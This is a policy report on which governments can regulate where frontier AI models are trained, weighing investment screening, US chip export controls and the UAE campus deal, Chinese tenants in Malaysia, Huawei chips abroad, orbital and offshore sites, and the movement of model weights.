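British officials are already looking harder at data infrastructure. It featured in 30 percent of the deals they called in for detailed review in the year to March 2026, up from 11 percent, while AI's share fell from 21 to 7 percent, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government Publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026). RUSI reports that officials called in 4.4 percent of the 1,220 notified deals they reviewed, or about 54, so these shares represent few deals. Officials issued nine final orders that year, only one of which blocked a deal.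 Three of the nine involved data infrastructure, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026).

Britain can also review the acquisition of assets. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The National Security and Investment Act* explains that an acquisition includes gaining any right or interest that lets the buyer use an asset or direct its use. A developer that leases a data center might therefore face a review even if it buys no shares. Some land and equipment abroad is also covered if it serves activities or customers in Britain.

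The table compares what the four regimes can review. It assumes that no Chinese party is involved.

| Event | CFIUS | US outbound rules | EU regulation | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigner takes control of an existing data center company | Yes | No | Mandatory if the state judged the company critical | Yes |
| Foreigner builds a new data center | Only at or near a listed site | No | If the member state chooses | Possibly, through land and other assets |
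| Foreign tenant leases a data center | Only at or near a listed site | No | Normally no | Possibly |
| Domestic company builds in a friendly country | No | No | No | Only with a sufficient UK link |

### A stake in Texas and a lease in the Gulf

Suppose an Emirati sovereign fund gets a 20 percent stake and a board seat in an American company that owns a training site in Texas. An American AI developer rents the whole site and owns the chips.

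CFIUS first has to establish whether the fund gains control of the company. The power to decide whether the company moves its facilities may well amount to control, in which case CFIUS can review the deal. If the fund has only the board seat, CFIUS can review the deal only if the company is a sensitive business, and a landlord that supplies a building and electricity may not be one. CFIUS might then have no jurisdiction over the fund's one-fifth stake in a frontier training site.

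If the fund instead buys 20 percent of the developer, and it designs its own advanced chips, the board seat is enough for CFIUS to review the deal. CFIUS could clear the deal on condition that the fund's director never sees technical information about the models. If the fund bought 30 percent, it would have to file with CFIUS before closing, because a foreign government owns the fund.

A year later the developer rents a new one-gigawatt site near Abu Dhabi that the same fund has built. CFIUS has no role, since no foreign investor is acquiring any part of a US business. The outbound rules don't apply either, because the Emirates are not a listed country and renting is not an investment. The only one of these US reviews that the second deal has to pass is export licensing for the chips. The fund now owns the building that holds the developer's model weights as well as part of the developer,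 but no investment authority has examined the two holdings together.

If the developer signed the lease before the fund bought its stake, CFIUS could consider the lease when reviewing the investment, and might ask for limits on what the developer keeps at the fund's site. If the investment came first, CFIUS would have to anticipate the lease.

Some existing deals resemble this. MGX, based in Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and G42, a founding partner of MGX, leads the campus where OpenAI was expected to rent space. CFIUS does not normally disclose which investments it has reviewed.

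If the second site were in Britain instead, the government could call in the developer's lease for review when it suspected a security risk. In an EU country, the fund's new building would face review only if national law covered greenfield projects.

### What it would take to screen locations

CFIUS could start by changing its practice, without new rules. Whenever it reviews a foreign stake in a frontier developer, it could ask where the company plans to train its models and whether the investor has a say in that, and set conditions if the investment creates a risk. This would not cover a developer with no new foreign investor.

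The Treasury could extend CFIUS's reach slightly by issuing regulations that add large training sites to its list of critical infrastructure. CFIUS could then review the Texas landlord even without a change of control. Its reviews would still cover only US businesses, so the change would protect American sites without limiting what American companies build abroad.

The United States would almost certainly need a new law to review an American developer's decision to train AI in a friendly country. The COINS Act covers only the countries it names, and the Emirates are not among them. The president could try to add a country through emergency powers, which President Biden used to create the outbound investment program in 2023, but would have to declare that investment in an American partner threatens national security. Even then, the program would cover a developer's lease only if the Treasury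 treated it as an investment.

The first draft of the 2018 law that expanded CFIUS would have let it review deals in which American technology companies supplied intellectual property and support to foreign companies, for example through joint ventures. Technology companies objected that this would duplicate export controls, so Congress dropped the provision and strengthened those controls instead. A developer that takes its model weights to a state-owned data center abroad makes a similar transfer, but export controls no longer specifically cover those weights.

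Host states could extend their screening more easily. The EU regulation expressly allows members to bring new data centers under their screening systems through national law. Britain could review more leases under its existing act, but in its guidance on new energy projects, *Applicability of the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the government promises not to use the power arbitrarily to interfere with new infrastructure. Both would be screening for their own security, which may have little to do with whether an American developer's weights are safe from the host state's officials.

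## What agreements with host governments and host-country law add

A home state can also bargain with the country where a data center stands. The home state offers something it controls, such as permission to buy chips, and the host promises things the home state could not order there, such as excluding certain customers. The United States has taken this approach furthest with the United Arab Emirates.

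### The agreement with the Emirates

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the Emirati president, unveiled a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover ten square miles and begin with one gigawatt. G42 would build it and American companies would operate the data centers. Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers could use the computing power. The Emirates promised strict measures to prevent the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and both governments agreed to strengthen the checks on customers.

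The release presents the campus mainly as a place to serve users, noting that nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometers of it. It doesn't mention training runs or model weights, so nothing in it would stop an American tenant from training a frontier model there. The Gulf states hoped for more than this, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that officials expected access to chips that would let G42 or the Saudi company Humain train their own frontier models.

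The White House said the Emirates would also "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers at least as large and powerful as their own, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report. This protects the American lead less than it seems to, because one-for-one growth would put only half of the new capacity in the United States, which received 78 percent of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026. A small stake in a site that would have been built anyway might also count as investing.

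The best-known figure in the deal, 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, came from unnamed sources cited by Reuters. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* says G42 would reportedly get 20 percent of them. At about 417,000 chips per gigawatt, the full campus would hold about 2.1 million chips, which would take a little over four years to import at 500,000 a year.

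### From licenses to a list

Chips arrived slowly, because BIS still had to license each sale. The first licenses of 2025 were tied to Emirati investment in the United States and excluded G42, according to Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* (2025). In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That was about a third of G42's reported yearly share. The Emirati ambassador confirmed delivery of a first batch in May 2026, a year after the announcement, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

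In July 2026 BIS changed the method. It took the Emirates out of Country Group D:4 and put them in A:5, a group of close partners that qualify for more license exceptions. It kept a license requirement for advanced chips but exempted the buyers on a list, which appears in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
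- G42 and its cloud company Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other companies can ask to be added to the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days. BIS also intends to look favorably on license applications that involve MGX.

The companies most likely to build in the Emirates therefore no longer need a license for their chips. OpenAI can send chips to Abu Dhabi without applying. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would have to apply or rent from a listed company such as Amazon. If it rented, BIS might have to decide whether a tenant counts as an end user.

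BIS can also use a license to set conditions for a particular building, and it gives up that opportunity with the exemption. The published list does not limit the number of chips, require a level of security or restrict training. BIS may have private assurances from the companies, but a listed developer could put a frontier cluster in Abu Dhabi without a public rule on how to protect the weights. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) points out that the end-use rules still apply, for instance on training models for Chinese military intelligence.

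BIS justified the change by citing military ties, Emirati help in the war with Iran, investment in the United States and the UAE's own export controls. The export controls are relevant to chip diversion, but none of these reasons is evidence that a given data center could keep out someone trying to steal model weights.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must reapply. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment to secure Microsoft's investment in 2024. American ownership would give the US government authority over the company as well as the chips, but the buildings would still be in the UAE, where the police can enter them.

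### Which terms are public, and who can enforce them

The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is only a few paragraphs long. It mentions the campus, "robust US security standards", and a working group to be set up within 30 days. It contains no chip numbers, penalties or procedure for settling disputes. The two governments also promise to make Emirati investment in the United States more efficient, so the agreement extends to investment screening. An Emirati fund could benefit both as the owner of a foreign site and as an investor in an American developer.

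| Term | How much is public | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| American companies operate the campus | Stated in a press release | The US government, by withholding chips |
| 500,000 chips a year | Press reports only | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Matching investment in US data centers | A White House summary | The US government, by withholding chips |
| List of approved buyers | Full text | BIS |
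| Conditions of individual licenses | Usually confidential | BIS |
| Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42 | Descriptions | The parties to it |
| G42's monitoring of its chips | Descriptions | Nobody directly, since it is voluntary |

Most of the enforcement depends on the supply of chips. The State Department made this explicit in March 2026, when it promised continued access "with demonstrable security compliance", as Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports. BIS can remove a company from the list quickly, because the law exempts these rules from public notice and comment. The Emirates can hold back investment or obstruct the site. A developer with weights in Abu Dhabi has no right under the published framework to enforce either government's commitments.

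The most unusual security term is the monitoring system. The UAE Embassy describes a "common operating picture" that uses cryptography to track every workload on G42's cluster, so that American partners can see in real time who is using the chips. G42 is testing it. In March the State Department still described it as something G42 and its partners were exploring, in addition to controls already in operation. If it works, it could expose a hidden Chinese tenant. It would do little against an authorized technician who copied a model, because it doesn't track the movement of files.

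### What has been built

The Abu Dhabi campus had no large cluster in service at the start of December 2026. Construction has finished on two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, and they are now entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The UAE embassy promises 500 megawatts in 2026 on its website, but the ambassador gave a figure of 200 in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). Two hundred megawatts is 4 percent of the planned campus and about a third of the power of the computing hardware at Microsoft's Atlanta site, the fifth largest in the world.

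The other 96 percent may end up elsewhere in the country, because the Iranian attacks led officials to consider a network of smaller sites. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect cost and timing, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

Saudi Arabia's May 2025 arrangements were mostly between companies. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, with chips for up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 chips. The US and Saudi governments signed a broader AI partnership that November. Saudi Arabia did not get a list like the Emirati one, so its buyers still depend on individual licenses.

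| Project | Plan | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW, of which 1 GW first | Buildings for 200 MW finished, not yet in service |
| Oxagon, on the Saudi Red Sea coast | 1.5 GW | Construction begun on the first 100 MW |
| Humain's Al-Saad site, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Construction contract out to tender |
| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 MW | First chips planned for the fourth quarter |

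The Oxagon entry comes from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and the Riyadh one from MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the expansion at about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip at the full 84 megawatts. That is about 30 percent more than the 2.4 kilowatts per chip assumed in the figure of 417,000 chips per gigawatt, so a Gulf campus will hold fewer of the newest chips per gigawatt than that. The projects under way come to a few percent of the more than six gigawatts Humain says it will build.

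### Steering with incentives

The Gulf agreements use chips as the reward. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, offers finance and diplomatic support and is open to projects in many countries. Since April 2026, the Commerce Department has been inviting groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications.

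Each group has to name the countries it wants to sell to and explain who will build, own and operate the data centers. Commerce chooses packages together with other departments. The winning groups can get help from federal agencies, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which covers losses from events such as war or expropriation. These groups still have to comply with export controls.

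Cheap loans alone may not change where many companies build, since that takes a very large subsidy. Insurance could matter more, because even a small risk of attack can outweigh the Emirates' commercial advantage. If a federal agency insured the site at a price below the real risk, the developer could ignore that risk and American taxpayers would bear it.

The program cannot yet have changed where frontier AI is trained, since even a 100-megawatt site usually takes about two years from approval to operation. Commerce could use the program's selection criteria to influence location without forbidding anything, by favoring packages that keep frontier weights in the United States or meet a high security level. But the program exists to sell American technology, so officials have little reason to turn down a willing buyer.

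### Why hosts want capacity at home

Data centers give the Gulf states a way to earn money from something other than oil and gas, by using electricity to produce computing power they can export. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Saudi newspaper report, describes data centers as central to the policy of diversifying away from oil and gas, and says that work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued through the war. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Saudi developer DataVolt wants to sell computing power abroad from its site at Neom, the new city region that includes Oxagon.

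Other governments care more about compute sovereignty, the ability to run important AI systems without another state's permission. A government with the machines on its own territory can inspect or seize them and decide who gets a grid connection.

A host government can also apply its own law to what happens inside a training cluster. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain for training an image model on its photographs, but dropped that part of the claim in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place there. If the cluster had been in Britain, the court would have had to rule on that claim. The European Union is trying to apply its copyright rules regardless of location. The preamble to its AI Act states that developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU should respect those rules wherever they trained the models.

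A host government's authority over its territory does not give it control over the operator's home government. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not. France could punish Microsoft afterwards, but it could not cancel the American law that binds the company. Authority over territory also does not give the host the next generation of chips, as G42 has found.

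### What the 775 projects show

Richardson and colleagues studied how often hosts are in this position. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand, and recorded 26 facts about each project. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion.

By investment value, host-country companies ran only 11 percent of this capacity, American companies ran 48 percent, and another 36 percent had no known operator. Among projects with a known operator, the American share was about 75 percent. All the AI projects that disclosed their processors used American designs, so even a host with its own operator usually depended on US export policy.

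The team also estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. It took an outside estimate that 54 percent stood on American soil and added the American-run share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

For AI data centers, where the American share abroad was 56 percent, the result was 80 percent. These figures measure possible legal claims, not control, and they are probably too high because the data include few Chinese projects. Epoch AI's newer estimates show the problem. If 72 percent of AI computing power is in the United States and American companies run 56 percent of the rest, the combined share is about 88 percent. China has about 10 percent, which would leave only 2 percent for everyone else.

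The search may also have skewed the sample, because its question was specifically about partnerships with large companies, and the largest cloud companies are American. The data are also old for such a fast-growing industry. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the Abu Dhabi campus alone would cost $150 billion, more than 40 percent of the value of all 775 projects. These doubts don't overturn the finding that local operators ran a small part of the capacity that governments hoped would make them independent.

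Building data centers at home also goes wrong fairly often. The team found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12 percent of all projects, and for 30 percent of those in Malaysia and 25 percent of those in France and the Netherlands. Some of the difference between countries may come from how thoroughly the local press covers data centers.

### Rules in Europe, Malaysia and China

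The European Commission relies mainly on funding. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aims to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The plan includes up to five "gigafactories", publicly supported sites for training very large models, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips were GB200s, all five sites together would have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, less than Colossus 2 has now. The plan also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to speed up permits and set common terms for the cloud services that public bodies buy. These measures would attract capacity to Europe, but they would not stop a European developer from training in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

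Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through Malaysia to another country. The government was responding to American worries about smuggling. The permit rule can stop a shipment to China, but it doesn't prevent a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Johor, the state next to Singapore where many of Malaysia's data centers stand.

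China's rules push its companies to use domestic hardware. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had ordered new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips, and had told projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign ones. Chinese data law also limits training abroad, because a company needs a government security assessment before it can export "important data" or personal data on more than a million people. A Chinese developer can still train on public text in Malaysia, but it has good reason to keep work that uses its Chinese customers' data in China.

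### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

China objected the day after BIS released its rule on remote access. The Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures without specifying any, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Yet the rule also supports part of China's own policy, because if Chinese developers can't rent large clusters in Southeast Asia, more of them will train in China, on Chinese chips where those are good enough. The rule will first hurt developers that need more computing power than the domestic industry can supply.

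Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil could raise a different complaint. Morrison Foerster notes that the new license requirement exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, so a Malaysian cloud company must wait for permission to buy chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without it. For a government that wanted local operators, this is worse than a rule that restricts everyone.

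Malaysia and Singapore became subject to a license requirement in November despite their earlier cooperation. Malaysia had introduced its export permits sixteen months before. According to the UAE Embassy, Singapore and the Emirates both belong to Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on secure supply chains for AI, but the Emirates got a list of approved buyers in July.

The five governments could follow the Emirati list and ask for exemptions for named local companies in return for investment, customer checks and monitoring. Few of them can offer anything close to the $1.4 trillion that the Emirates have pledged to invest in the United States. They could instead tighten their own checks on tenants, which would address the American complaint more directly, or let their operators buy more Chinese chips. Malaysia has the strongest bargaining position of the five because American companies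 already want to use the sites there.

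## Where the existing tools stop: six cases

Each US power over a foreign data center depends on a particular fact about the project, such as which country the chips are going to or where the tenant is headquartered. If a project doesn't meet that condition, the power does not apply, however serious the risk. Six cases, with different countries, developers and hardware, show where this happens.

### An American developer in a partner state

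Suppose an American developer rents a one-gigawatt data center abroad from a local company and trains its next model there. The country determines what the US government can demand.

In Saudi Arabia, the exporter needs a license for the chips. BIS could require an American operator, a given security level or the removal of the weights after the run, or it could forbid frontier training there. In the Emirates, a developer on the approved list needs no license if the final recipient and every other end user are also on the list. In Malaysia, an American company can buy chips without a license if the exporter reports the shipment.

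The Malaysian exclusion may also help a developer whose landlord buys the chips. Morrison Foerster describe it as covering "ultimate consignees or end users" with American headquarters. A tenant that controls the whole cluster could argue that it is the end user, even if the local landlord takes delivery and owns the hardware. BIS would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

These differences do not match the level of danger. Iran has damaged data centers in the Emirates and threatened the Abu Dhabi campus by name, yet a listed developer can send chips there more easily than to Saudi Arabia.

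Even a strict license cannot prevent a missile strike or stop the host government from ordering the landlord to open the building. BIS can reduce the possible loss by limiting the number of chips or keeping the most valuable weights elsewhere. After delivery, its main threat is to withhold the next shipment.

### The same project in a close ally

If the developer moves the project to Norway, it no longer needs a license. CFIUS has no role either, because no foreigner is investing in a US business. No US export, investment or cloud rule requires the developer to tell the government about the site, so officials might first learn of it from a press release.

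BIS can sometimes impose a license requirement by writing to a company, without issuing a public rule. In August 2022 it used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China without a license. But BIS can only do this for a use or user that the regulations already treat as dangerous, and they don't treat an American developer in Norway that way. BIS would first have to write a control for frontier training sites. If the Norwegian operator already had the chips, BIS would also have to treat the new training run as a change of use, as it now does for large Chinese tenants.

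Since January 2025, Norwegian law has required data center operators to register with the national communications authority and maintain adequate security. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty applies wherever the company trained the model, including in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

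That European duty is less demanding than the SL5 standard. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers to name the attackers they defend against, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. This is close to SL3. A developer could follow the code and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. The duty may not apply at all to a model that a developer never offers in Europe and keeps for its own research.

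US law barely applies in this case, but being in Norway adds little danger. The country has independent courts, and no hostile neighbor has struck its data centers. Most of the remaining theft risk would also exist in Texas.

### An allied developer at home

Mistral, a French AI developer, is the closest real example of a company in an allied country that might train a frontier model domestically. If it did so near Paris on Nvidia chips, the exporter would need no license to ship them to France, and the headquarters test would not apply because Mistral is French. The United States could claim jurisdiction through the chips, but no US rule uses that claim to set conditions for the training run.

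Washington can also reach some foreign sites through American cloud companies, but not a cluster that the French developer runs itself. Richardson and colleagues found that domestic companies operated 19 percent of the non-US AI projects by value, compared with 11 percent of all projects. They also found more than $10 billion in projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa that had no identifiable US or Chinese operator. Some of these may have an American operator that public reports did not name.

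France has all the powers that Washington lacks in this case. It governs both the territory and the company, and EU law adds duties to assess and reduce the model's risks. Because France is both the host and the home state, foreign compulsion and leverage over the site, as defined for an American company abroad, do not arise. The United States does have leverage over France, since it could stop chip sales to the country.

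Theft matters to both governments because a rival could use a stolen French frontier model as readily as a stolen American one. But the French site would be no safer from hackers if the same company rebuilt it in Spain.

### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

Suppose a company based in Shanghai rents 750 H100s in Johor, Malaysia. The chips provide about 11.9 million TPP, just under the licensing threshold, so the remote-access rule does not require a license. The company could rent the same number from each of five unrelated operators, for a total of 3,750 H100s, without a license if BIS did not consider the sites linked. That would be only about 0.25 percent of the computing power at Colossus 2. It would support useful research and smaller models, but a frontier training run would take far too long.

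BIS has another chance to ask about tenants when a Malaysian operator orders new chips, because Malaysia now has a destination requirement. BIS has no such chance with chips the operator had before November 2026, unless the operator provides a Chinese customer with enough capacity to pass the threshold.

With 5,000 H100s, the Shanghai company has about 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold. The exporter or operator then needs a license if it knows about the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse the license, and it threatens companies involved in evasion with temporary export bans or addition to the Entity List. It may also downgrade the status of a country that tolerates evasion.

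Policy for existing operators changed quickly. In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told bona fide operators that they need not stop ongoing activity if they otherwise complied with the regulations. The November rule replaced that assurance with a 90-day deadline for operators with large Chinese tenants.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and its government said data centers must comply with the new rule (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Nvidia reportedly went further than a license requirement by telling manufacturing partners, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Tanner, *Nvidia’s manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*). If a supplier refuses to ship, local operators may lose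 chips that BIS would have licensed.

Enforcement remains difficult because outsiders cannot see who uses a cluster. Tanner writes in *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access* that the Malaysian company YTL Power denied a media report that its data center unit had helped give Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips. Contracts, payment records and usage logs could settle such a dispute, but the operator holds most of them.

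### Huawei chips in third countries

Most US influence over a training site depends on the supply of American chips, so a site that used other chips would escape most of that influence. Huawei is the most likely alternative supplier. Its cloud division opened its Ascend 950 computing service to overseas customers on November 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the system can sustain a training job for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. But overseas customers can use a cluster in China remotely, so the launch is not evidence that large Huawei clusters exist abroad.

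The best-documented plan for exporting the hardware is in Egypt. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) describes Huawei's offer to supply the Egyptian government with 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training and 600 Ascend chips for inference. Huawei proposed to build the sites in twelve months. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

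Huawei advertises 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the 950 series, which gives each chip a TPP of about 8,000. If all 2,008 chips were of this type, their combined TPP would be about 16 million, roughly equal to that of 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s or 400 of its GB200s. Egypt could train modest models with them. As of August, nobody had confirmed a completed export of Ascend chips to any country.

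In September, Malaysia's government was considering a larger purchase. It was leaning toward Huawei's older 910C chip for a $494 million project but had signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). The aim was greater control over national data (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, a Bloomberg report). The whole budget would pay for about 16 megawatts at the Abu Dhabi campus's cost of $30 billion per gigawatt. In June, Huawei was only considering whether to deploy Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

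The United States claims authority even over these chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Chinese AI chips, including specific Ascend models, risked violating its export controls. Penalties could include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The legal theory is that Huawei or its suppliers probably used American software or equipment without the necessary permission. If so, the foreign direct product rule would cover the chips, and someone who knowingly used them could share in the violation.

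Stan notes that no government had openly tested this claim by September. American officials could not enforce it inside an Egyptian ministry without Egypt's help. But they could deny Egypt or Malaysia future Nvidia chips, which is a serious threat as long as Huawei's chips remain far behind.

The host state could still inspect a Huawei site, set security standards and restrict its customers. China could give orders to Huawei, the operator. The gap exists mainly for the United States, which would struggle to find out what the cluster was training and would have few ways to stop the training, whether the site was in Cairo or Kuala Lumpur.

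### In orbit and at sea

There is still very little computing hardware in orbit. China launched twelve satellites for a computing constellation in May 2025. That November, the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 chip and used it to train a small language model. Google planned to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips in early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites, but applying is only an early step toward a working cluster.

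The power supply shows the difference in scale. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, and a panel that converts a quarter of it produces 340 watts per square meter. Generating a gigawatt therefore takes about 2.9 million square meters of panels, nearly 1,200 times the area of the main solar arrays on the International Space Station. Engineers could spread the panels over many satellites, but the satellites would then need very fast links to share a training run.

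Space law applies in orbit, although no government has territory there. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state must authorize and continually supervise its companies' activities in space. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. If several states take part in a launch, they agree on which one will register the satellite, and a company could look for a lenient one. The FCC also licenses the radio links of American satellites.

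US export regulations do not treat launching an item into space as an export. An American company could therefore launch chips from Florida without triggering the BIS controls that normally apply to shipping them abroad. If it later rented them to a Chinese developer, BIS might struggle to apply the new remote-access rule, which covers data centers "wherever located" but still requires an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. Renting out the chips probably would not count as an export, although giving a Chinese company control of the satellite would.

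At sea, the law depends on the distance from shore. A coastal state has sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles from shore and can regulate installations built for economic purposes up to 200 nautical miles. Farther out, the state whose flag a ship flies has jurisdiction over it. Chips sent from the United States to a floating data center are still exports, but rules that classify destinations by country are hard to apply on the high seas.

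The offshore data centers that companies have built are close to land. Microsoft ran an experimental one off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and China has underwater sites near Hainan and Shanghai. All of these are under the ordinary authority of a coastal state. Projects for the open ocean are at the pilot stage and far smaller than a training campus.

### May the weights move?

When a developer trains a model abroad, its most valuable file, the model's weights, ends up in another country. The US control on closed weights would have covered some of these files, because the *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended US jurisdiction to certain weights produced abroad. BIS deleted that control in November 2026, so the provision on foreign-produced weights no longer applies to anything.

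An American developer that finishes a training run in Abu Dhabi can now leave the weights there, copy them to Texas or send them to a data center in Kuala Lumpur, generally without a US license. It has no general duty to delete the Abu Dhabi copy when its lease ends. BIS could make deletion a condition of a chip license, but a listed developer does not need one.

The developer still may not send controlled technology to embargoed countries or blocked companies without permission, and US citizens and companies may not support certain weapons or military-intelligence work abroad. It is less clear whether weights produced entirely abroad count as an American item. That could depend on how much American technology went into them. Weights that the developer publishes for anyone to download normally fall outside the export regulations.

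BIS could restore a control on closed weights because its definition of an export already covers electronic files. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, but has not treated remote use as one. A restored control could therefore cover a copy of the weights in Oslo but not questions that Norwegians send to a model in Texas.

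Chinese tenants benefit from the same omission. A company that trains a model in Johor can usually send the finished weights to Shanghai without a separate US license, because the November rule covers the hardware but not the weights. Above the threshold, BIS could forbid the transfer as a condition of the hardware license, but below it there may be no license to attach that condition to.

Host-country law can be stricter. European data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If its weights still contain personal data, a company needs a legal basis to move them from Norway to the United States. This would usually mean paperwork rather than a ban, because companies routinely use standard contracts for such transfers.

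### The cases compared

| Case | Power that applies | What it can require | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer in a partner state, local owner | US chip license in Saudi Arabia; exemptions in the Emirates and Malaysia | Limits on chips, use and access; little under the exemptions | Host orders, leverage, attack, later movement of weights |
| US developer in Norway | Norwegian law; EU duties if it offers the model there | Registration and basic security | Theft by a capable state; notice to Washington |
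| French developer at home | French and EU law | Security and risk reduction | Theft by a capable state |
| Chinese tenant in Malaysia, under the threshold | US license for new chips only | Customer checks on new shipments | Several small rentals; weights sent to China |
| Chinese tenant in Malaysia, over the threshold | US end-use license | Refusal, or conditions on use | Hidden customers and misuse of exempt capacity |
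| Huawei chips in a third country | Host law; Chinese law over Huawei; disputed US claim | Host safeguards; US penalties | US oversight of training and tenants |
| Orbit | State of registration; radio licensing | Authorization and supervision | Rentals that involve no export |
| At sea | Coastal state, or flag state farther out | Local or flag-state safeguards | Lenient flag states |

The United States has no general legal power to review an American developer's decision to lease a data center in a friendly country. It also cannot use controls on hardware to regulate a foreign company whose chips are made without the relevant American inputs. It could try to persuade that company's government or offer better chips, but it could not order the site to close. A US statute could give the government authority over the American developer much more easily than over the foreign one.

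The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could do more about the close-ally site than it does now, by tying chip supplies to a security standard or restoring the control on model weights. BIS says the November rule is meant to stop restricted users from getting around the controls through data centers in third countries. The rule therefore subjects a Chinese tenant in a Norwegian data center to close scrutiny but does not cover how an American tenant in the same building protects its model. The orbit case is similar, because the US government authorizes American satellites but has not used that authority to control who rents the chips on them.

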